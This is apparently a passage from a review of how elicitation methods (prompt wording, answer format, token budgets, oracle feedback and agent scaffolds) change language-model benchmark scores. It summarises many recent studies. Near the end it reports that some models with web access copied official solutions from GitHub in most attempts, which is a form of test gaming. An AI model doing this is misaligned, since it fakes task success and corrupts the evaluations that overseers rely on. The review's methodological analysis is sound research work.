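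Hu and Frank's finding about explicit questions has therefore held up better than the idea that probabilities are always the less demanding test. This supports Harding and Sharadin's argument that a fair comparison tests each model under the conditions that suit it best, even if those conditions differ between models. Some small models cannot begin a test in its usual form. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) left out models with fewer than 9 billion parameters because its software could not reliably get them to use tools.

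### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so its success at a task is only indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They consider that evidence stronger when the fine-tuning took very little computing compared with the original training.

The number of examples matters for a similar reason. There are 8.1 million ways to multiply a four-digit number by a three-digit one. If a model is given ten examples and then solves hundreds of other problems, it cannot have memorised the answers from those ten. It may still have learned the method from them, especially if they included the working and the model could already add. If it needs 100,000 examples, it becomes more likely that the examples taught it to multiply.

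Evaluators can also check whether the improvement transfers to tasks outside the training examples. A model that has memorised answers or learned a narrow trick should fail on longer numbers or on problems worded as stories. But successful transfer doesn't prove that the ability was there before, because newly taught skills can transfer too. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that training models on long problems in a related task, such as addition without carrying, helped them with longer problems in ordinary addition.

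A third check is to give the same examples to an untrained model with the same design. If the untrained model learns just as quickly, the examples alone could have taught the skill. If it learns nothing, the first model's earlier training must have contributed something, which might be an ability to multiply or only general skills such as reading digits and following a format. To distinguish these, an evaluator could train the first model on an invented operation that it cannot have seen. If it learns that operation equally fast, its speed at learning multiplication is weak evidence that it could already multiply.

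One of Firestone's examples shows how hard it can be to judge whether a model already had an ability. Many image networks labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, because they relied on texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images whose texture did not indicate the object, and these networks labelled cats with elephant skin as cats. Firestone concludes that the networks had been able to use shape all along but had never needed to. But they used shape only after training on altered images, so they may have learned to use it during that training.

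There may be no sharp line between having an ability and lacking it. Suppose a multiplication takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the whole problem only about 0.08% of the time ($0.7^{20}$). If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the model will solve about 82% of problems. This looks like a new ability if we score only the final answers, but scoring each step would show that the model has become more consistent at something it could mostly do already.

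Harding and Sharadin likewise think that fine-tuning an existing model differs only in degree from training a new one that starts from the old one's internal numbers. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by how much computing the fine-tuning requires. An evaluator could then report that amount without deciding whether the training revealed the ability or taught it.

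## How much do prompt wording and answer format change a model's score?

Unlike fine-tuning, a new prompt doesn't change the model. If changing only the wording reliably raises the score without giving away the answer, the earlier test missed something the model could already do. How often that happens depends on how evaluators normally run their tests.

### What a routine evaluation looks like

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of academic papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used a language model to sort the papers and found 18,574 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming.

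They first found that most papers test models that are behind the best available. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the leading model of the time. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is roughly 8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most papers do not state when the tests were run, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date six months before publication. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

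Many papers also leave out test conditions. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their working before they answer. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and 524 of these evaluated a model with such a mode. Only 111 (21.2%) disclosed whether it was on. Of the papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had access to any.

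Only the second finding bears on hidden ability. Testing an old model is like sampling the wrong pond, where the count may still be accurate. If researchers don't report a setting, the model might have done better with a different one, but they may also have used a good setting and not mentioned it. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they cannot tell how many results would change.

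They do illustrate how poor settings might add up on a programming benchmark, where nine successive downgrades lower a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. But six of the nine steps are estimates, and the three measured ones also switch to an older model, which mixes the effect of the settings with the effect of the model.

Readers can easily miss these limits. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of about the models tested.

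### From a prompt to a setting

Reasoning modes grew out of a discovery about prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how, in 2022, Wei and colleagues helped models solve math word problems by including worked examples in the prompt, with every step written out. Someone had to write new examples for each kind of task. Later that year, Kojima and colleagues found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised scores on many benchmarks, though often by less than examples written for the task did. Neither method worked on models that were too small.

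In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that trivial formatting also affected scores. Sclar and colleagues saw large swings when they changed the capital letters, spaces and separators in prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, notes that this sensitivity persisted in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

Developers have since trained models to write out their working without the step-by-step prompt of 2022. In some models, users can switch this behaviour on or off, and nearly four-fifths of the papers in the audit left out that setting.

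### Right answers that the scoring missed

Some of the sensitivity reported earlier came from how answers were scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions for each. For multiple-choice questions, they first scored the four open models with a common automatic method that compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions. When they instead had Gemma 2 write its answer and asked a second model whether it was correct, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the 12 versions fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

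The automatic method had recorded failures where the model knew the answer, much as Heins and Harder's count left out colonies less than a millimetre across. A well-designed scoring program can avoid this error. On a mathematics benchmark, the software already recognised different ways of writing the same expression, and its results were as stable as the second model's.

Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of the answers. On 73% of the questions, the answers were right for all 12 versions or wrong for all 12. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was only 52%. So the instructions still affected many individual answers, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the total.

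The grading model may be sensitive to its own prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure this sensitivity instead of assuming there is none. Hua and colleagues checked one benchmark with a different grading model and got almost the same scores.

### Wording and the newest models

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports the clearest null result. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, using three different prompts. In the first, Ku only asked for the answer. In the second, Ku told the model it was an expert instructor and gave it a procedure for eliminating wrong options. In the third, Ku told the model to reply with a single letter and nothing else.

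GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. For both models, Ku could rule out differences of more than two percentage points. None of the other six models showed a significant difference, although the scores of the two smallest were too noisy to rule out a modest difference. By contrast, switching off thinking lowered the scores of the two models where this was possible by up to 8 points.

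These scores are so close to 100% that a better prompt could hardly raise them, though a bad one could still lower them a lot. The single-letter prompt did not lower them, probably because the models could still work through each question before giving the letter.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in two similar models. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the answer letter and ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each type.

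| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words and similar damage | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around it | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Romanou and colleagues took the worst result in each group, so the averages over all changes would be smaller. Step-by-step reasoning gave little protection against damaged text. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason this way, its average loss from three of the most harmful changes fell from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

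A benchmark without typos overstates how well a model performs in everyday use, where prompts often contain them. This doesn't show that the benchmark misses abilities the model has. To show that, researchers need to find questions that the model fails in the standard wording but answers correctly in another.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, tested more than twenty models, typically with seven to ten wordings of each question. On two mathematics benchmarks and one of tool use, 20% to 24% of the questions were ones the typical model got right in some wordings and wrong in others. The share was 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

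Faghih and colleagues gave four models five attempts at each question, either with one wording throughout or with five different ones, to separate the effect of wording from the ordinary variation between attempts. Different wordings raised the share of questions answered correctly at least once by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the share answered correctly every time by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Both changes were significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

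Repeating one prompt therefore underestimates the best score a model can reach and makes the model look more reliable than it is. The four models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and two small open models, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the strongest models of late 2026.

Averaging over many wordings hides how consistently a model answers each question. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and always fails the other 40, while a second answers each question correctly in 60% of its wordings. Both average 60%. If we test five random wordings of each question and require at least one right answer, the first model scores 60% and the second 99% ($1 - 0.4^5$). If all five answers have to be right, the first still scores 60%, but the second scores about 8% ($0.6^5$). Milder versions of this difference are common. Faghih and colleagues compared pairs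 of models with nearly equal averages and found that in about half the cases, the better model depended on which of these two standards they applied.

### The cost of a fixed answer format

Software that calls a model often needs the reply in a fixed layout, such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free-form answers with answers in JSON and three other layouts on mathematics, science and logic problems. With thinking switched off, just asking for a layout lowered the average scores of six open models by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Of four commercial models, the oldest lost 5.2 points and the other three gained slightly.

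*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) used harder problems and a more demanding layout, with fields for the known values, the approach and each step of the solution. The table compares accuracy with ordinary step-by-step working to accuracy with JSON. The first four rows cover competition problems from the hardest level of a standard collection, and the last covers AIME, a harder contest.

| Model | Ordinary working | JSON |
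|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (AIME) | 96.2% | 91.0% |

Haiku is the most instructive case because it matches Sonnet with ordinary working. Its loss came largely from replies cut off by the token limit. GPT-4o mini lost just as much when Fan quadrupled its limit, so the limit cannot explain its loss. Opus 4.7's loss was 7 of 133 problems.

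Lee and colleagues had found no loss for Haiku on a different set of competition problems. The two results are compatible, because Fan's problems were harder and the layout required much more writing. In both studies, it helped to let the model solve the problem freely and then put the solution into the required layout. In a separate set of runs, this raised Haiku's accuracy from 54% to 82%.

Researchers disagree about whether scores fall because the prompt asks for a format or because software enforces it by blocking any token that would break the format's rules. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss in open models to the request, which lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, while enforcement lowered them by a further 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse for three open models. Asking for JSON did little harm and sometimes helped, but enforcing it lowered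 scores by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B and 25.3 with Llama-3.1-8B.

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, so their conflicting results are more likely due to the problems or the prompts than to the choice of models. The second study used easy school mathematics, and Fan also found that asking for JSON made little difference on such problems.

### Larger models that write too much

The length of an answer can affect a model's score, as can its layout. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* describes a test of 31 models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), small models did better on average than large ones. The researcher then retested three small and four large models on those 115 problems, telling them to answer in under 50 words for mathematics or under 10 words for reading questions.

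The large models' accuracy rose from about 40% to 66%, while the small models' fell from 84% to 81%. The large models overtook the small ones on the mathematics and science problems, but those made up only 24 of the 115 problems. The large models stayed behind on the other three benchmarks, and on one of these, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, brevity did not narrow the gap.

Part of the improvement may come from how the researcher chose the problems. If someone picks problems on which large models happened to do badly, almost any change of prompt is likely to bring the scores closer to normal. A script also extracted the answers, and it has more chances to pick out the wrong number from a long reply. A fair check would compare the brief prompt with another new prompt of ordinary length, on problems chosen in advance.

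The seven models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and DeepSeek, all from 2023 or 2024. None was a reasoning model, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, which do much of their reasoning before they start the visible answer.

### How choosing the best prompt inflates a score

Trying many prompts and keeping the best one is a natural way to look for hidden ability, but luck raises the winning score. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the prompt. On a test of 100 questions, its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of

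$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts, the best will score about 59% on average, even though all 20 are equally good. On new questions, the winning prompt will fall back to about 50%. With 1,000 questions, the same search would add only about 3 points. The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because most tests include questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

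The perfect score in Ku's title shows how luck can affect scores near the top of a scale. It came from a recent LSAT with 77 questions. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 correctly with the plain prompt, 76 with the expert prompt and 74 with the single-letter prompt. DeepSeek-R1 missed one question with the plain prompt and none with the other two. Given their accuracy on the larger set of questions, the five strongest models would be expected to get about three perfect scores in 15 runs by chance, and they got exactly three. An accuracy of 97% or 98% therefore describes these models better than 100%.

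Choosing the best wording separately for each question inflates the score far more. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on about 20 rewordings of each problem. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on school mathematics in the original wording. It scored 99.2% if a correct answer in any wording counted as success, and 38.2% if it had to answer correctly in every wording. On harder mathematics, counting a correct answer in any wording raised Mistral-7B's score from 9.0% to 46.6%.

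Thakur and colleagues describe each failure that turned into a success as a hidden capability. Scores under the generous rule cannot establish this, because guessing also raises them. A program that picked at random among four options would average 25%, but with 20 independent guesses per question it would be right at least once on 99.7% of questions. The eight models scored 90% to 97% by this rule on MMLU, which has four options per question. The strict rule understates ability, since one faulty rewording is enough to turn a success into a failure. Thakur and colleagues used language models to check the rewordings and did not compare the models' judgements with people's.

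Holding back questions for a final run, as the International Network recommends, corrects for luck in choosing a single prompt. It doesn't help with choosing the best wording for each question, because that requires a way to recognise the right answer.

### Finding the right prompt without knowing the answer

Elicitation is easy when the evaluator knows what to ask for. For instance, when Shigemura asked for examples of problems solved by miracles or coincidences, the models usually gave them, although they had never used such a solution without being asked. This is a weak example of hidden ability, because the original prompts never called for a miracle and the models had not failed at anything. But it shows that a sample of a model's ordinary output can be a poor guide to what it can produce.

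The harder case is a model that fails at a task the evaluator cannot check. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, describes an attempt to create such a case. The organiser had given Claude Opus 4.6 a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from an Ancient Greek textbook. The accents on Greek words change with the words around them, and the model corrected only some of the accents. It could fix the rest after repeated prodding. It also placed every accent correctly when the organiser translated the passage into English and asked the model to translate it back.

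The challenge was to get a correct answer from Opus 4.6 without knowing any Greek. The organiser received just over 20 entries, and none that used this model succeeded. Most entrants asked the model to check its own work, or generated many answers and had it choose the best. Neither approach helped, because the model rarely identified accents as something to check and never generated the correct accents for some of the words. It seemed to the organiser that these strategies did worse on average than simply giving the model the exercise with thinking switched on.

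One entrant eventually got a correct answer from Opus 4.6 by stressing how many tokens it could use and how strict the grader would be. But this came after a failed attempt, and by then the entrant had already learned the solution.

This is only one exercise, and at least one person objected that filling in a blank does not normally involve changing the accents on the surrounding words. If that is right, the model may have misunderstood the task. Even so, the translation shows that it could apply the accent rules, and people who didn't know what was missing tried more than 20 times without getting it to do so.

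About a week after the challenge began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. The organiser tried it on the exercise without turning the thinking mode on correctly. The model failed, and the organiser concluded that the challenge was still open. With the mode on, Opus 4.7 solved the exercise at the first attempt.

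## How much do computing budgets, tools and scaffolds change a model's score?

Claude Opus 4.7 needed its thinking mode for the Greek exercise. That mode uses tokens, and most tests limit how many a model may use. McFadyen and colleagues tried to measure how much ability those limits hide. Their main experiment covered six models and five benchmarks. They added results that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had already collected from two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks, with five runs per task under each set of conditions.

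The first hacking test has 71 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking a code or getting into a computer system. The second, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Models could use up to 50 million tokens on each challenge and 100 million on the simulated attack.

The hacking tests used a setup similar to the main experiment's, which combined large budgets with summarised records and repeated answers. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept these methods simple, so a specialist who tuned the scaffold to each benchmark might get higher scores.

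### The success curve

For each run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. If run $i$ first succeeded after $\kappa_i$ tokens, then $S_i(t)$ is 0 for any budget $t$ below $\kappa_i$ and 1 from there on. A run that never succeeds stays at 0. The success curve is the average over all $N$ runs:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t)$$

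Suppose a model attempts a task five times. Three runs succeed, after 200,000, 800,000 and 3 million tokens, and two never do. An evaluator who stopped every run at 500,000 tokens would report a success rate of 20%. The rate would be 40% with a limit of 1 million tokens and 60% with a limit of 10 million.

One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget. This shortcut assumes that a model works the same way whatever its limit. The research organisation METR (2026) points out that a person who expects to work for a day will plan differently from one who has a week, and a model that knows its budget might also adjust its plans.

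McFadyen and colleagues also wanted to know whether a curve was still rising when the budget ran out. They took the gain from the last doubling of tokens and converted it into a gain per tenfold increase:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{S(\text{cap}) - S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

A model that scores 50% at 5 million tokens and 51.5% at 10 million has a slope of about 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens, since $\log_{10} 2$ is about 0.301. They called the remaining growth weak if the slope was below 1 point per tenfold increase, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

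By this measure, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at the cap. No model was still improving at the cap on HealthBench, and results on the other benchmarks were mixed.

This threshold is easy to cross by chance. In one feedback condition on TerminalBench, a model makes 430 runs, so each success adds 0.23 points and two late successes count as continued growth. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one late success is enough. The finding is convincing for TerminalBench mainly because the result is the same for all six models.

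### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 published descriptions of tests on these benchmarks to find out how many tokens other evaluators normally allow, but 42 gave no token limit. Tests on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro usually limit the time or the number of steps instead, so the researchers checked how many tokens their own runs on these two had used by the point where the published limit would have stopped them. This gave a range of usual token budgets, and they measured how much scores rose with budgets above the top of that range.

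Some budgets grew far more than others, so the last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget. This is each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew. It is a rough guide because the curves are not straight lines.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
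| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained little because its budget grew by only 37%. Allowing for that, it responds to extra tokens almost as strongly as FrontierMath does.

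The two largest gains are uncertain. The FrontierMath sample had 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training. On Humanity's Last Exam, the published limit of 64,000 tokens covers only those a model writes, while the success curve also includes those it reads, so the comparison may start from too small a budget and overstate the gain.

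HealthBench is the clearest case of a test where extra computing adds little. A budget 625 times larger added a third of a point, and all six models had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from July 2026, suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack. A model that gives medical advice without tools has no comparable way to check its answers. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may lack the medical knowledge, or that the grading model may not recognise a better answer. They also leave open whether another scaffold would raise scores more.

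The July post reports that a larger token budget raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, much more than the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points in the paper. The difference comes mostly from the starting budget. The post compares 1 million tokens with 10 million, and 1 million is near the bottom of the usual range for TerminalBench, about 930,000 to 7.3 million. Most of the improvement comes between 1 million and 7.3 million tokens, so the paper's comparison leaves it out.

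Either starting point is defensible. The top of the range corresponds to TerminalBench's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but half of its tasks allow 15 minutes or less, which is closer to 1 million tokens. AISI also does not say whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. The six models averaged about 66% on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. If TerminalBench alone had risen by 25%, they would have started at about 53% if the rise was relative, or about 41% if it was in percentage points.

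### Hacking tests and long tasks

AISI had found signs of the same problem in March 2026. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular ran older and newer models with far larger token budgets than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved only with 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until recently, extra tokens had rarely helped, because models lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from mistakes.

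Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points, so further gains soon require very large budgets. If every doubling adds 3 points, going from 1 million to 64 million tokens adds 18, and adding another 18 would take about 4 billion tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracks four AI systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and reports that the systems kept improving, but that each tenfold increase eventually added fewer points than the one before.

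At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. An attacker could easily afford that, but an evaluator has to pay it for every task, model and repetition. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations needed hundreds of millions of tokens by August 2026. It introduces software that stops repeating a task once the estimate of the model's score is precise enough. In trials, this saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because one rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

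On both AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and does not affect the short ones. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The token budget has a large effect on time horizons, a common measure of progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that it completes at a chosen success rate. AISI, which uses an 80% success rate for its hacking tasks, estimated a time horizon for the best models of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The smaller budget also made progress look slower, as the upward trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger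 one.

These horizons are rough estimates. METR, which developed the measure, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% success horizon on software tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. The direction of AISI's result is more certain than either figure, because a larger budget can only add successes to the same set of runs.

On some tests, but not all, a token limit hides more ability in newer models than in older ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably, but did not always use fewer tokens. On the capture-the-flag challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in tokens. On the other three benchmarks they compared, this gain hardly changed from one generation to the next.

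### Repeated answers and oracle feedback

Long runs help partly because the model can answer again. In the main experiment, the model could keep trying, but the software ended the run if several answers in a row meant the same thing. The table shows how much the success rate rose between the first answer and the last, with and without oracle feedback on whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with oracle feedback (points) |
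|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The effect on the exam makes sense because the models had no tools there to check their answers. Without feedback, 98% of runs on the exam ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Feedback that an answer is wrong can prompt the model to try another, though most of the gain took 12 or 13 answers. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the models could not work through a list of options.

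Testing with oracle feedback is fair for hacking and for mathematics with a proof checker, because answers in both can be checked reliably. It overstates how well the model would answer an expert's open question.

The figures without feedback are generous too, because they count any correct answer as a success, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

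Scores on HealthBench rose about 14 points with repeated answers but barely rose with a larger budget, because most of the gain came within the first three answers, which use few tokens. Some of the gain may come from errors by the grading model, whose scores differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The best of several scores is likely to be one that the grader set too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that applies to an average of the scores, not to the highest one.

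On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, the grader was too strict. In a sample that the two stronger models checked, it rejected 22 of 184 correct answers and accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong ones. Most of these errors came from three questions, so the overall error rate is uncertain, but the true scores were probably somewhat higher than reported.

### Several attempts instead of one

An evaluator can also divide a budget among separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each used a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs raised the share of solved questions from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, they added less than 3 percentage points.

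On longer tasks, models need a larger total budget before several short runs beat one long run. Ten runs overtook one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on the exam, but only at 23 million or more on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also benefited less from restarting. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested what happens when the model has to choose. They gave five low-cost models 100 programming problems each. With a single attempt, the models solved 84% on average. When each model wrote three programs for a problem and then chose one, the average fell to 75%.

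The problem was mainly in how the models chose among their programs. In many cases the model returned no usable choice, and the software recorded a failure. Yang and colleagues then tried other selection rules on the saved programs. Keeping the first available program whenever the choice failed would have raised the average to 87%. Choosing the program that passed the most of each problem's public example tests would have raised it to 91%. An evaluator who saw only the 75% average might have concluded that extra computing makes these models worse at programming, although the models had written a correct program for at least 91% of the problems.

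### Three scaffolds on GAIA

A scaffold determines how a model uses its budget. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as finding facts on the web and reading files. Starace published the hypotheses and plan in advance and ran each question three times with five models.

In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and using a tool. In the second, the model takes three roles in turn, planning the work, carrying it out and judging the result. In the third, it writes a complete plan and then follows it. The table gives accuracy on the harder of the two levels tested, excluding runs that failed because of a software error at Anthropic.

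| Model | ReAct | Plan, act and judge | Plan, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The largest gap was 28 points, for Opus on the harder level. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the three Claude models, this held on the easier level, where the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but not on the harder level.

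The 28-point difference is hard to interpret, partly because the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor, so some of its disadvantage may come from the tools. The two scaffolds with equal tools differed by only 1 point for Opus, but by 4 each for Sonnet and GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku. In this fairer comparison, the scaffold mattered far less to the strongest Claude model than to the weakest, though Gemini's gap shows that a strong model can still be sensitive to the choice.

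Of 6,255 planned runs, 348 did not finish. All 348 used Claude models, and 314 involved the software error, which mostly affected the two scaffolds with planning. Counting the failed runs as wrong answers halves the gap for Opus to 14 points. Leaving them out may make the planning scaffolds look too good, because the error tended to occur in long runs, which probably involved harder questions.

Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, contrary to the original plan, to save money. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly replace the thinking this mode would have provided, so the gaps could be smaller with reasoning on.

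Other comparisons give mixed evidence on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models and seven scaffolds. When a score of 0.8 on a task was enough for success, the correlation between a model's strength and its variation across scaffolds was −0.73, meaning stronger models tended to vary less. When only full marks counted, the correlation was +0.16, close to no relationship. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison by Hu and colleagues in which stronger models gained less from a more elaborate scaffold on software repairs but more on open-ended programming.

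### A different scaffold or another run

Some published gaps are larger than the ones on GAIA. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists results from a small set of software problems ("harness" is another common word for a scaffold). Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, and GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. The scaffolds differ in many ways, so the figures do not show which part caused the gaps.

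A poor connection between the scaffold and the benchmark can produce such a gap on its own. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) cite a test in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. They also point out that most comparisons run each combination only once, which is not enough to tell a better scaffold from a lucky run.

Liu and Han ran seven models with three widely used programming scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest problems from a standard software benchmark, the median comparison showed different outcomes on 13% of problems when a run was repeated, 13% when the scaffold changed, and 26% when the model changed.

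No scaffold was best for every model. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, solved 36 to 38 of the 45 problems in every run, regardless of scaffold. With so few problems, a real difference of 13 points would go undetected about half the time, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 problems. On the larger set, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were 5 points or less.

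A few differences were too large to be chance. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, probably because it does not ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. The reply broke off this way in 34 runs, and 33 of them failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard problems, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent, so the same scaffold can hide ability in one model and bring it out in another.

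The results on GAIA and on software problems are less contradictory than they seem. Liu and Han compared mature products on tasks that can mostly be done with a command line, while Starace's scaffolds had different web search tools. The reasoning mode probably matters too. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning for one Qwen model, the model's score fell by 11 points with mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly with the other two scaffolds.

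Taking away a tool does little harm if the model has a substitute. Claude Opus 5 solved almost the same number of hard problems in Claude Code after Liu and Han removed either its file-editing tools or its command line. Adding a tool can raise a score by letting the model copy the official solution. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded it from the code-sharing site GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the models' internet access.

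## Can anything in AI testing do the work of the microscope?

A test with a larger token budget or a better scaffold can show that an earlier test missed an ability, but the new test may miss abilities too. Microbiologists had a better comparison, because a direct count under a microscope includes cells that grow on no known medium. The equivalent for AI would be a measure of ability that does not depend on the model succeeding under a particular protocol. The main candidates are fine-tuning, readings of a model's internal numbers, retests of older models and statistical forecasts.

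### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

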